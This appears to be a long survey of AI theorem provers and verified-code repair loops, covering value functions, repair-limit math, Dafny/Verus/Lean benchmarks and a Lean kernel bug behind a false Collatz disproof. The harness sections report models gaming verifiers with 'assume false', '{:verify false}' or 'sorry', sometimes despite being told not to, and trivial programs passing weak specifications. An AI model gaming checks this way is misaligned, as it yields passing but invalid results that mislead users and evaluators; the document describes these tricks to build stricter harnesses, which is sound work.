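Models were trained to guide proof search before LeanProgress. Kripner and Straka trace step-by-step neural search to Holophrasm, a prover for the formal language Metamath that predicted how worthwhile it was to continue from a proof state. GamePad (2019) trained models to evaluate positions in proofs in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. HyperTree Proof Search (2022) searched over trees of subgoals, and QEDCartographer (2025) used reinforcement learning to evaluate states in branching Coq proofs.

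Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the best-known system of this kind, solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after two to three days of computation on each. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its network, which outputs both tactics to try next and a value for the current proof state.

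Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the value is minus the number of tactics left. If the goal splits into subgoals, the value counts only the longest branch. Suppose a proof needs eight more tactics. The value is −4 if they form two branches of four, and −7 if they form branches of one and seven. Adding the branches together would give −8 in both cases. Hubert and colleagues chose the longest branch because it encourages splits into subgoals of balanced difficulty.

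The search turns a value V into a score Q = γ^(−V − 1), where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a state one tactic from the end scores 1, and a state five tactics from the end scores about 0.66. As in LeanProgress, the search doesn't rely on this estimate alone. It adds a bonus that is larger for tactics the network rates as probable and smaller for tactics the search has already explored often. When several subgoals remain, the search favours the one that looks hardest, since the proof is incomplete without it.

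AlphaProof trains its value function on human proofs from Mathlib and on proofs and disproofs it has found, and discards failed attempts. So, like LeanProgress, it has no examples labelled as dead ends. However, it also tries to disprove statements, which gives it another way to deal with false ones.

AlphaProof solved 33.2% of a set of past Olympiad problems when given two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 43.7% when given 12 hours of chip time. These results reflect the whole system, including a network trained for about 80,000 chip-days, so they do not isolate the value function's contribution.

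### A critic that can recommend giving up

VERITAS uses an ordinary language model as its critic, with no special training. The critic estimates the probability that a few more steps will finish the proof from each new state. It is instructed to answer 0 if the remaining goal is false and to give a low number if the goal is no simpler than the original theorem. The search drops states rated below 0.05.

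The critic also rates each theorem before the search begins. If the estimated chance of success is below 0.1, the theorem gets two rounds of search instead of ten. Acharya and colleagues compared these ratings with the outcomes for two models:

| Estimated chance | Solved with Claude Haiku 5.5 | Solved with GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
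| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
| 0.6 or more | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

The low ratings could partly have caused the failures, because those theorems got less search. But three other methods used their full budgets on the same theorems, and none solved more than two. The critic was good at picking out hopeless theorems but less good at grading the rest. The search solved more than 80% of the theorems rated between 0.3 and 0.6, about the same share as in the top group.

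Removing the critic raised the cost of the search by 41% with Haiku and 26% with Luna. The number of theorems solved also rose, from 212 to 213 with Haiku and from 202 to 207 with Luna. The difference of one is within the variation between runs, but the difference of five may be a real loss from using the critic. Acharya and colleagues' results are evidence that a critic saves money, but not that it helps find more proofs. Across the two models, the critic also marked 21 theorems as false as stated, one of which the search then proved.

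### Scoring a split into lemmas

Goedel-Code-Prover, which Li and colleagues trained to verify programs in Lean, scores a plan instead of a proof state. The model proposes several lemmas and a proof that they imply the goal. A plan is good if its lemmas are easier to prove than the goal.

The system first checks that Lean accepts the proof of the goal from the lemmas, and that a tool called quickcheck finds no counterexample to any lemma in up to 1,000 random trials. The quickcheck test is needed because a false lemma can imply anything. For example, a model could propose a lemma that some list is empty and also has positive length, and then "prove" any goal from it.

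If a plan passes both checks, its score depends on how much smaller the lemmas are than the goal G. The size d of a statement is the number of logical and program operators in it. The score is

S = max(1 − D/d(G), 0), where D = T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)).

D is a smooth maximum of the lemma sizes, so it is slightly larger than the largest one, and T controls the smoothing. In the developers' example, a program finds the number that appears only once in a list. The goal has 18 operators and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. A plan that fails either check scores 0.

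Unlike the other guides here, this one comes close to being a rank. D is never smaller than the largest lemma, so a positive score means that every lemma has fewer operators than the goal. If the system accepted only plans with positive scores, the splitting would have to stop, because the number of operators cannot fall forever, but the final lemmas might still be unprovable. As described, the system doesn't require a positive score while it searches. It stops after 128 rounds or when another split would leave more than 32 open lemmas.

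On Verina, a benchmark of small programs, the raw score ranked a proved problem as simpler than an unproved one about 90% of the time. But the raw score is not normalized by the size of the original goal, so part of this result may only reflect that short theorems are easier to prove. Training the model with S as a reward raised its success rate on Verina by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points in a single training run. Most of the model's benchmark score came from other parts of the system.

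The developers also tested the operator count on human-written lemmas. It gave a positive score for 9 of 14 theorems about program correctness, but for none of 10 theorems in pure mathematics. Mathematicians often prove a theorem from a more general lemma, which can be longer than the theorem itself. The count is a sensible guide for program specifications, which expand into many operators, but a poor one for mathematics.

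### Provers with and without an estimate

Some recent systems have a language model judge plans directly. *LEAP* (2026) uses a reviewer to reject plans that Lean accepts but whose subgoals are ill-posed or no easier than the original. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a critic gives each proposed step up to 25 points on each of four criteria, including whether the step reduces the remaining work. Unlike an operator count, these judgments can take a goal's meaning into account, but they are still a model's opinions.

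Prediction can also save checking time. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trains models to predict whether Lean will accept a complete proof. The models' predictions were right 87.8% of the time, and combining them with real checks shortened each training step by about 31%, with almost no change in the trained prover's single-attempt success rate. An occasional wrong prediction is tolerable in training, but only Lean's check can establish that a finished proof is valid.

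Other provers don't estimate how many steps remain. BFS-Prover uses best-first search with no learned critic, and its developers argue that this can outperform more complex tree search when the model that proposes tactics is strong. Its second version solved 86.1% of miniF2F with a 32-billion-parameter model. Provers that write whole proofs have done better, with Seed-Prover reaching 99.6%. NanoProof, which uses a value function like AlphaProof's, solved 50.8% in up to 16 attempts, but used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search can match large ones given the same amount of computing power.

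*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) compares a single agent with a search that needs no numerical score. The single agent, GPT-5.4 with access to Lean and up to 50 model calls per task, solved 95.0% of 423 program-verification tasks. In the search, a parent agent reads the work of several subagents and decides which should continue. The best version of the search solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks and used fewer tokens, but the single agent did better on the hardest tasks, where working without interruption mattered most.

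## A formula for how long a repair loop takes

Yao's single agent stopped after at most 50 model calls. Every repair loop needs a limit like this, and Dantas and colleagues propose calculating it. Their model has four stages, from generating code to solving the verifier's formulas. Each attempt passes the current stage with probability δ, and after a failure the loop tries the same stage again.

### Where 4/δ comes from

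Let m be the average number of attempts it takes to pass one stage. The loop always makes at least one attempt. With probability 1 − δ that attempt fails, which leaves the loop where it started, with another m attempts to go on average. So

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ.

The number of attempts at a stage follows the geometric distribution. If δ is 0.5, the loop passes a stage on the first attempt with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4, and on the third with probability 1/8. Each stage takes two attempts on average, so four stages take an average of eight.

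The formula 4/δ gives the average number of attempts, although Dantas and colleagues call it a bound. At δ = 0.5 the average is eight, but 36% of runs take longer because their first eight attempts include fewer than four successes. A developer who wants 99% of these runs to finish would need to allow 17 attempts.

Their formula underestimates the chance of a very long run. It multiplies a constant by (1 − δ)ᵏ, where k is the number of attempts, but the true chance shrinks more slowly as k grows. At δ = 0.5, the formula gives a chance below 0.01% of needing more than 17 attempts, while the chance under the model's own assumptions is about 0.6%.

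### What the 90,000 trials tested

Dantas and colleagues support the formula with what they describe as over 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. In each trial, a program drew four random waiting times from the geometric distribution and added them up, without using a language model or a verifier. The experiment took about 0.10 seconds of processor time.

The results match the formula closely. The average was 8.012 attempts at δ = 0.5, where the formula gives 8, and 39.876 at δ = 0.1, where it gives 40. This is expected because a geometric waiting time has an average of 1/δ, so the sum of four has an average of 4/δ, and the mean of 10,000 such sums will almost certainly be close to that. A mismatch would have revealed a bug in the simulation.

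The 100% completion rate also follows from the assumptions. A trial counted as a success if it finished within 1,000 attempts, and even at δ = 0.1 the chance of needing more is about 4 in 10⁴¹. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that real systems "will virtually always converge", although they leave tests with real models to future work.

The paper lists values of δ from other papers, ranging from 0.36 to 0.88. One is 0.479 for Baldur, a system that writes proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle. That figure is the share of theorems for which Baldur found a whole proof. It doesn't measure the chance of passing one stage, or the chance that Baldur's next attempt will succeed on a theorem it has just failed to prove.

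### When a failure undoes earlier work

The model assumes that the loop never repeats a stage it has passed. In practice, a new invariant can contain a syntax error that stops the program from compiling. A failed proof can also reveal that the code is wrong.

Suppose a failure at the last stage sends the loop back to the first, and δ is 0.5. The first three stages take six attempts on average, and the last stage adds one. The loop then restarts half the time. The expected total number of attempts, E, therefore satisfies E = 7 + E/2, so E is 14.

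If every failure sends the loop back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. One success takes two attempts on average. If a streak of some length takes E attempts on average, the next attempt is equally likely to extend or end it, so a streak one success longer takes an average of 2(E + 1) attempts. The averages for one, two, three and four successes in a row are 2, 6, 14 and 30.

The difference is much larger for a weaker model:

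| Effect of a failure | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the current stage | 13.3 | 8 | 5 |
| Return to the start after failing the last stage | 36.7 | 14 | 5.9 |
| Return to the start after any failure | 174.9 | 30 | 7.2 |

Real repair loops sometimes make a program worse. Tan trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write and repair Dafny programs in up to four attempts. On one task, the model's first attempt compiled, but Dafny could not prove an invariant. The second attempt removed most of the code and still compiled. The third and fourth did not compile at all.

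How often this happens probably depends on the system. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026), which used tests to judge security fixes, reports that repairs rarely broke working functions. A loop can also undo bad repairs. In *SkillForge*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a Dafny repair loop that returns to the version with the fewest errors if the error count rises for two rounds.

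### When more attempts stop helping

If a task is impossible, or the model repeats one mistake forever, δ is zero and the formula gives no limit. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) describes a case where a model changed a wrong invariant into a second wrong one, then a third, and eventually returned to the first. Even when the prompt included the exact values that made the invariant fail, the better of two models repaired only 16% of incorrect invariants.

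An average value of δ can hide such tasks. Suppose a model always passes every stage on half of its tasks and never passes the first stage on the other half. The tasks it passes take four attempts each, and the others never finish. But its average δ is 0.5, for which the formula gives eight attempts.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest a milder version of this. They gave GPT-5.5 descriptions of 178 programs and allowed five rounds for each:

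| Round | Programs still unverified at the start | Verified in this round | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 127 | 71% |
| 2 | 51 | 21 | 41% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 17 | 2 | 12% |

If the success rate had stayed at 71%, we would expect fewer than one program to remain unverified after five rounds. In fact 15 remained. (Liu and colleagues report an average of 1.8 rounds for the programs that passed, but these counts give 1.36.)

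The rate can fall even if the model gets no worse at repairing any particular program, because easy programs pass early and later rounds contain a larger share of hard ones. Restarting the loop many times from the same failed program would show whether that program's chance of passing also changes from one attempt to the next.

Some of the gains may also come from changing the task, because Liu and colleagues' loop can add preconditions or postconditions when it diagnoses a gap in the specification. Dafny verified 91.6% of the final programs, but only 86.5% were also equivalent to the reference programs.

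Tan's repair results were much worse. In the validation logs, 87 of 320 runs (27%) passed on the first attempt. If each later attempt had had the same chance of passing, three more attempts would have fixed about 143 of the 233 failed runs, but they fixed only three. Tan's prompts included only the original task, the latest failed program and its errors, so a growing history of failures can't explain the drop. In the training logs, 52.5% of the runs that failed at first later collapsed into empty or nearly empty edits.

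The stages also differ in difficulty. During Tan's training, the share of validation attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that passed verification rose from 1–2% to about 10%. A single δ for all four stages would hide this difference. Adding the average waiting times for each stage would give a better estimate, provided that each stage's success rate stayed constant and failures didn't undo earlier work.

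Stronger models can benefit from longer loops. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 15 rounds of repair on 77 classical algorithms. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its initial pass rate, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving early.

If a model levels off early, starting again may be a better use of the budget than continuing the repair. GPT-OSS-120B verified 21% of the Dafny tasks in one run of up to 15 rounds and 44% in at least one of ten such runs. The ten runs used up to ten times as many attempts, so this comparison alone does not show that restarting is more efficient. Zhao and colleagues also compared the two with equal computing budgets and found that, for current open models, longer repair did no better than parallel sampling.

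### Counting passed stages or proved conditions

Since a loop can go backward or get stuck, the number of stages it has passed is a poor predictor of how much work remains. A loop at the last stage may need only one more attempt, or it may never succeed because the statement it is trying to prove is false. More detailed counts have the same problem.

In *VeruSteer*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied repair loops for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs that uses Z3. They scored each program by how many proof obligations (conditions the verifier must prove) Verus verified, and broke ties in favor of the program with fewer reported errors.

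One of their examples adds the numbers from 1 to n. Verus could not prove that a loop invariant held after each pass, or that the sum stayed within the range of a 64-bit integer. The default rule tried to fix the possible overflow first. The score started at five verified obligations and one error and was the same after all five rounds.

The loop succeeded within five rounds when it repaired the invariant first. Even then, choosing the next repair by the best immediate score would have failed. Fixing the overflow led to six verified obligations and three errors, while fixing an assertion led to five verified obligations and two errors. Only the assertion fix, which had the lower score, led to a verified program. The final version had nine verified obligations, probably because the repairs had added new ones, so the score does not measure progress through a fixed list of obligations.

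The 4/δ model has a problem because the chance of success depends on which error the loop tries to repair and what it has already changed. Jiang and colleagues trained a selector to choose the next error from the program, the verifier's messages and the repair history. They tested it on 1,270 recorded sets of repair attempts, all starting from programs that Verus had rejected. Within five rounds, the default rule led to 185 verified programs and the selector to 194. The gain is small partly because most loops never had different kinds of error to choose between.

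A model can also waste attempts by editing the wrong place. In the security study, this accounted for between two thirds and all of the remaining failures in most settings. More attempts won't help much if the model keeps editing the same wrong place.

### A loop that must stop

Limiting the number of attempts guarantees that a repair loop halts, provided each attempt ends. If the limit is five, the number of attempts left falls from 5 to 0. This number is a rank in the strict sense because it is a natural number that decreases on every pass, so a Dafny program running the loop could use it as its termination measure. Each model call and verifier run also needs a time limit to ensure that every attempt ends.

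The number of stages left is not a rank, because it stays the same after a failed attempt. When δ is above zero, Dantas and colleagues' loop reaches the end with probability 1, but it is still logically possible for it to fail forever. The counter rules out endless failure whatever the model writes, even when δ is zero, but it guarantees only that the loop stops.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies a loop in which one model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it. Shrivastava proves that the loop stops within a fixed number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the drafts. An earlier version of the project also claimed that the drafts must converge on a single answer. Shrivastava withdrew that claim for lack of proof and now only conjectures that successive drafts change less and less on average. The experiments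 support the conjecture, but the changes shrank at every step in only about 5% of runs.

Convergence would not have ensured a good answer either. On 60 test questions, the first draft scored 0.700 on average and the sixth 0.670, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the best draft for each question would have raised the average to 0.785, but none of the practical stopping rules could identify that draft. A formal verifier makes the choice easier, because the loop can stop at the first program the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the loop still needs a rule for whether to continue, restart or give up.

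A useful loop should therefore report why it stopped. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes agents that end every run with either an accepted answer or a refusal that names the failed check. In a small pilot on ten multi-step research questions, agents without such checks answered none and ran until they hit a limit. The best version with checks answered eight and declined the other two. These checks examine only one run's output and prove nothing about other inputs, but they let the calling program tell an accepted answer from a run that hit its limit.

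A developer can set the limit on rounds using the measured success rate in each round, weighing the likely gain from another attempt against the extra work and the added risk of a wrong acceptance. In Liu and colleagues' loop, the fifth round tried 17 programs and verified two of them.

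## Scoring the same programming tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean

How often a repair loop succeeds depends on the verifier as well as the model. *A benchmark for vericoding*, from September 2025, has the largest collection of tasks for comparing verifiers, with 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus. For each specification, a model must write both the program and its proof. Nine models each had five attempts at most of the tasks and received error messages after each failure. Together they solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% in Verus (GPT-5) and 17.9% in Lean (GPT-5).

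These figures don't compare the languages fairly, because a model translated many of the specifications and the versions can differ. Zhao and colleagues give the example of finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For [3, 1, 2, 5] the answer is 3, from 1, 2 and 5. The Lean specification requires the right answer, but the Dafny and Verus specifications only require a result between 0 and the length of the list, so a program that always returns 0 would pass them.

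### One specification in three languages

Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri, published in February 2026, to remove this problem. Experts wrote specifications for 77 textbook algorithms, from sorting to maximum network flow, and made each specification mean the same thing in all three languages. For the subsequence task, every version requires that some increasing subsequence has the returned length and that none is longer.

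Each model writes the program and the proof and can revise them, with 15 rounds of repair for Gemini 3 Flash and eight for GPT-5.3 Codex. If the verifier accepts the result, a second model checks it for cheating and for use of a different algorithm from the one requested. The table shows how many of the 77 tasks passed before and after this review.

| Model and stage | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
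| Gemini 3 Flash, verifier only | 43 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, after review | 31 (40.3%) | 19 (24.7%) | 6 (7.8%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, verifier only | 38 | 11 | 18 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, after review | 33 (42.9%) | 9 (11.7%) | 9 (11.7%) |

Zhao and colleagues describe a steep rise in difficulty from Dafny to Lean. That fits Gemini's results but not Codex's. Codex did better in Lean than in Verus before review, and equally well in both after review. Both models did best in Dafny.

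The review also changes the size of the gap, because it removed 12 of Gemini's Dafny solutions but only one each in Verus and Lean. Across models, some of the rejected solutions assumed a contradiction or left out a proof. Others met the specification with a simpler algorithm than the task asked for, such as a union-find structure (which tracks the group each item belongs to) without the path compression that makes it fast. Such a program is correct by its specification, so the score after review partly measures whether the model followed instructions.

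### What the gap between languages can show

The model, the tasks and the number of rounds are the same within each row of the table, so a large gap must come from the language and its verifier. But the languages differ in several ways. Dafny has unbounded integers and manages memory automatically. Verus programs use machine integers that can overflow, and they must follow Rust's strict memory rules. Lean usually needs a more explicit proof. The models' training data probably also contains different amounts of each language.

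Gemini's errors may help explain the gap between Dafny and Verus. Automation alone can't explain it, because both use Z3. In Dafny, Gemini fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the proof, but in Verus these errors continued through all 15 rounds. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that don't exist, and it also misapplied real ones.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models make syntax errors in Verus partly because they were trained on too little Verus code. Training one model on more Verus code and repeating the test would check this. They also acknowledge that keeping the specifications aligned across the three languages can make them unnatural in Lean, so specifications with the same meaning may not be equally easy to work with.

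The test is also too small to separate models with similar scores. If the 77 tasks were a random sample of such algorithms, a score near 40% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The two-task difference between Codex and Gemini in Dafny is therefore almost no evidence that either model is better at Dafny.

### Later results in Lean

In March 2026, Goedel-Code-Prover, which Li and colleagues trained to split proofs into lemmas, proved 48 of the 77 Lean tasks (62.3%). Its task was easier than Gemini's because it only had to write the proofs. GPT-5.2 had already written the programs, and the researchers had checked them by hand.

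Having the programs does not seem to explain most of the improvement, because general-purpose models with 128 attempts at the same proofs scored between 5.2% and 18.2%. But they wrote each proof in a single pass, while Goedel-Code-Prover could search and repair, so the computing budgets were not equal.

By October 2026, EasyProver had resolved all 77 tasks, meaning that it had proved either the statement or its negation for each one. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built the system around Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training. They don't say how many of the 77 were refutations. EasyProver can change only the proof, so it did not have to write the programs. It also uses many agents at once, and without a test of Fable 5 working alone with Lean, we can't tell how much of the result comes from the model.

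Current systems are capable of writing the Lean proofs that most models failed to write in February. Running a current model on the original tasks in all three languages would show whether the gap between languages has also closed.

### What counts as a pass

A harness has to check more than the verifier's final message. Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *DafnyBench*, published a simple rule for 782 Dafny programs, most of them from GitHub. They removed the assertions and loop invariants from each program and asked a model to put them back. An attempt passes if it meets three conditions:

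1. Dafny verifies the program.
2. The model has kept all the preconditions and postconditions.
3. The model has not used "assume false" or "{:verify false}".

Loughridge and colleagues illustrate the third condition with a binary search. Without its invariants, Dafny reports that an array index may be out of range and that it cannot prove a postcondition. If the model adds "assume false" at the start instead of restoring the invariants, Dafny reports "3 verified, 0 errors", as it does for the correct answer. The verifier then treats the rest of the method as unreachable, and any claim about unreachable code holds. The marker "{:verify false}" turns off verification of the method.

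Taken literally, the rule still allows a model to write "assume 1 == 2", which has the same effect as "assume false". It also doesn't require the model to keep the original code, although the prompt does. The postconditions of this binary search only cover results that are −1 or a valid position in the array, so a method that just returns −2 satisfies both. The benchmark's scripts may be stricter than its published rule.

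AlgoVeri's prompts forbid a longer list of constructs:

| Language | Unproved facts | Other ways around the check |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | assume, axiom, expect | verify false, extern |
| Verus | assume, admit | attributes that begin with "verifier::" |
| Lean | sorry, admit, axiom, constant | partial, unsafe, extern, implemented_by |

In Dafny, "extern" marks code as written in another language, so the verifier trusts its specification without seeing the code. A prompt can forbid such constructs but can't enforce the ban. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes used "assume" and "sorry" despite being told not to, and their reviewing model had to catch these cases. A script that searches for forbidden words is more predictable, but it can miss an equivalent construct.

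EasyProver's harness is stricter. It freezes the file up to and including the theorem statement, so the model can change only the proof. Lean's comparator tool then checks that the finished file compiles, contains no "sorry" and depends only on permitted axioms.

Even this check needs care with AlgoVeri, because some of its Lean tasks already contain "sorry", mostly in place of simple termination proofs for functions in the task. A theorem about such a function depends on the axiom sorryAx even if the model's own proof is complete. If the harness permits sorryAx for these tasks, we can no longer tell from the list of axioms whether the model also left a gap. Filling in the missing termination proofs would solve the problem.

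### Time limits and repeated attempts

A harness also needs a time limit, since a verifier may run for hours without returning an answer. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows 300 seconds to check each Lean proof. A proof that takes 290 seconds on one computer could fail on a slower one. For Dafny, setting the limit in Z3's resource units would make the results depend less on the machine.

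Most benchmarks report a score called pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. To estimate it for one task, researchers can make n independent attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three tasks:

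| Task | Successes out of 10 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.59 |

For task B, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The model's score rises from 40% to 59% just because it gets more attempts.

Now suppose one of the two successful proofs for task B takes six minutes to check and the time limit is five. Task B then has only one success, so its pass@5 falls to 0.50. The average pass@1 falls to 0.37 and the average pass@5 to 0.50, although the model wrote the same proofs.

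The k in pass@k is a poor measure of total work. Xin and colleagues report pass@8 with up to three repairs per attempt, which can take up to 32 model calls. EasyProver's results are for pass@1, but its hardest proofs used more than 300 agents in a single run. DafnyBench allows ten attempts in one repair loop, so the attempts are not independent. The best models solved about 54% of its programs on the first attempt, and Claude 3 Opus reached 68% by the tenth. Scores would be easier to compare if papers also reported the cost or the number of tokens.

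### Several functions and whole repositories

DafnyBench is now too easy to separate the strongest systems. Dafny verifies 26.9% of the benchmark's programs without any restored hints. The best score for a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in September 2025, when the vericoding researchers tested newer models. Together, those models solved 96%. The programs come from public sources, so models may have seen the answers in training. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that fine-tuning let a model beat much larger proprietary ones on DafnyBench, and its developers took this as a sign that the benchmark might not measure general ability.

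They responded with an early version of DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of programs with several functions. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 400 programs of two to five functions that call one another. The model has to write specifications that fit together. Suppose Double(x) returns 2x, but its postcondition only guarantees that the result is at least x when x is not negative. That is true, and Dafny can verify Double, but it can't prove that Double(Double(x)) returns 4x, because it uses only the postcondition at each call.

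The best model verified 2% of the 300 programs made of chained functions, even with eight attempts. The models had verified more than 58% of programs on earlier single-function benchmarks. If each function in a chain of five had an independent 58% chance of passing, about 7% of such chains would pass on a single attempt, and shorter chains would pass more often. So independent mistakes don't fully explain the failures. Part of the drop may come from having to write the specifications, which benchmarks such as DafnyBench supply.

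VeriSoftBench, from February 2026, tests proofs inside larger projects. It has 500 theorems from 23 Lean repositories, including compilers and cryptographic tools. On average, a theorem depends directly or indirectly on about 38 definitions and lemmas from other files in its project, compared with three for tasks in Verina. Xin and colleagues left out theorems that Lean's standard automation could prove by itself.

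The researchers tested each model in two conditions. In one, the model received only the relevant definitions and lemma statements, which they selected using the human-written proof. In the other, it received as much of the whole repository as would fit, always including the relevant parts.

| Model | Selected context | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
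| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Finding the right lemmas is therefore only part of the difficulty. Gemini still failed on 59% of the theorems when it had the relevant material and little else. It did worse when definitions depended on one another in longer chains, with 38.0% for chains of one to three steps and 21.1% for chains of seven or more. (All the reported groups scored below the overall 41.0%, so they may leave out some easier tasks.)

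Changing the harness also made a large difference. On a separate set of 100 tasks, Gemini solved 65% when it could see the lemmas stated earlier in the same file and 41% when it could not.

### Faults in the tasks

If a postcondition requires a result above 5 and below 3, no program can return one, and every attempt that follows the rules fails. To look for faults in some of AlgoVeri's hardest specifications, Zhao and colleagues proved in Lean that each part can be satisfied and that removing any part would allow unintended results. These proofs do not rule out a conflict between parts, because "above 5" and "below 3" can each be satisfied separately. A verified solution that follows the rules shows that the parts do not conflict, as long as some input meets the precondition and the program always terminates.

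Provers can find other faults by proving that a statement is false. According to Zhao and colleagues, the AI company Harmonic reported errors in 10% of Verina's specifications, although Verina's developers had validated them with tests. Ganguly and colleagues refuted nine of the 600 statements in NTP4VC, a set of verification conditions from industrial software. A statement can be refuted with a single input for which it fails, so the fault may be a bug in the program or a missing precondition rather than an impossible postcondition.

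Other specifications repeat the implementation. DafnyBench gives an example from Clover, an older benchmark it draws on, in which a method computes x*3 and the postcondition is that the result equals 3*x. A method this simple may have no better specification. But a model can solve the task by copying the formula, and if the formula is wrong, the program will be wrong in the same way.

The vericoding benchmark partly guards against models copying the specification as their solution by putting specifications in "ghost" functions, which the verifier can use but the compiled program can't call. A model can still retype the function's body as ordinary code. In tasks such as longest increasing subsequence, AlgoVeri avoids this by specifying what makes an answer best without giving a recursive formula for finding it.

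Overly weak specifications are harder for a harness to catch, because a trivial solution breaks none of the harness's rules. The vericoding researchers had a model compare each translated specification with its original, then inspected five successful solutions for each language and source. In this sample, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The sample included only solved tasks, and weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so their share of all tasks may be lower.

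When the program is fixed, a weak specification can still require a long proof. Ganguly and colleagues created new tasks by translating Rust programs into Lean and having a model write statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. One of the proved statements is about a function that sorts the numbers at even and odd positions separately. The proof adds 307 lines to the file because it has to show that six loops finish without an error. But the theorem states only that the output is as long as the input, which would be true even if the function did not sort anything.

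## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with help from an AI model, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that the Collatz sequence reaches 1 from every positive integer. The proof contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda is an independent kernel for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

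Kumar's proof exploited a bug in the kernel, as de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in the postmortem. It did not show that some starting number never reaches 1, as a real disproof would have to. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of "False" and reported the bug. Anything follows from "False", so the same trick could just as easily have "proved" the conjecture true.

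The reduction to a proof of "False" without extra axioms showed that either the logic or the software was at fault. A surprising theorem alone would not have shown this, because it might have been a discovery. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

### The missing check

An inductive type is defined by the ways its values can be built. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by another list. The list type also has a parameter, the type of its items.

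A type is nested if its definition uses the type itself inside another inductive type. A tree, for instance, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type, in effect a special "list of trees", and treating the tree type and the auxiliary type as ordinary types that refer to each other.

A phantom parameter, one that no part of the data stores, does not appear in the auxiliary type. Suppose lists had a second parameter for a unit, such as metres, that no part of the list stored. The auxiliary type for "list of trees, in metres" would contain the trees but not the metres. The kernel checked only the types that remained in the auxiliary type, so it never checked the expression given for the unit. That expression could break Lean's typing rules, and a proof could use it to derive "False".

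Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks these parameters before it sends a definition to the kernel. Triggering it required metaprogramming (Lean code that constructs definitions and proofs), which can send a definition directly to the kernel.

The first fix made the kernel check the types of phantom parameters. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), a later, stricter change makes the kernel reject any definition in which the type being defined appears with parameters other than the definition's own, including in places that earlier checks could miss.

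### Why nanoda accepted the proof

Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug. The bug involved projections, which extract one field from a structure, such as the first number in a pair. Each projection names the type of structure it applies to, and nanoda did not verify that name. The Collatz proof placed an expression that exploited this bug where the official kernel didn't check.

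Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested that the two discoveries came at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. Mario Carneiro wrote it in Lean, a different language from the kernel's, but its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's code and copied the mistake.

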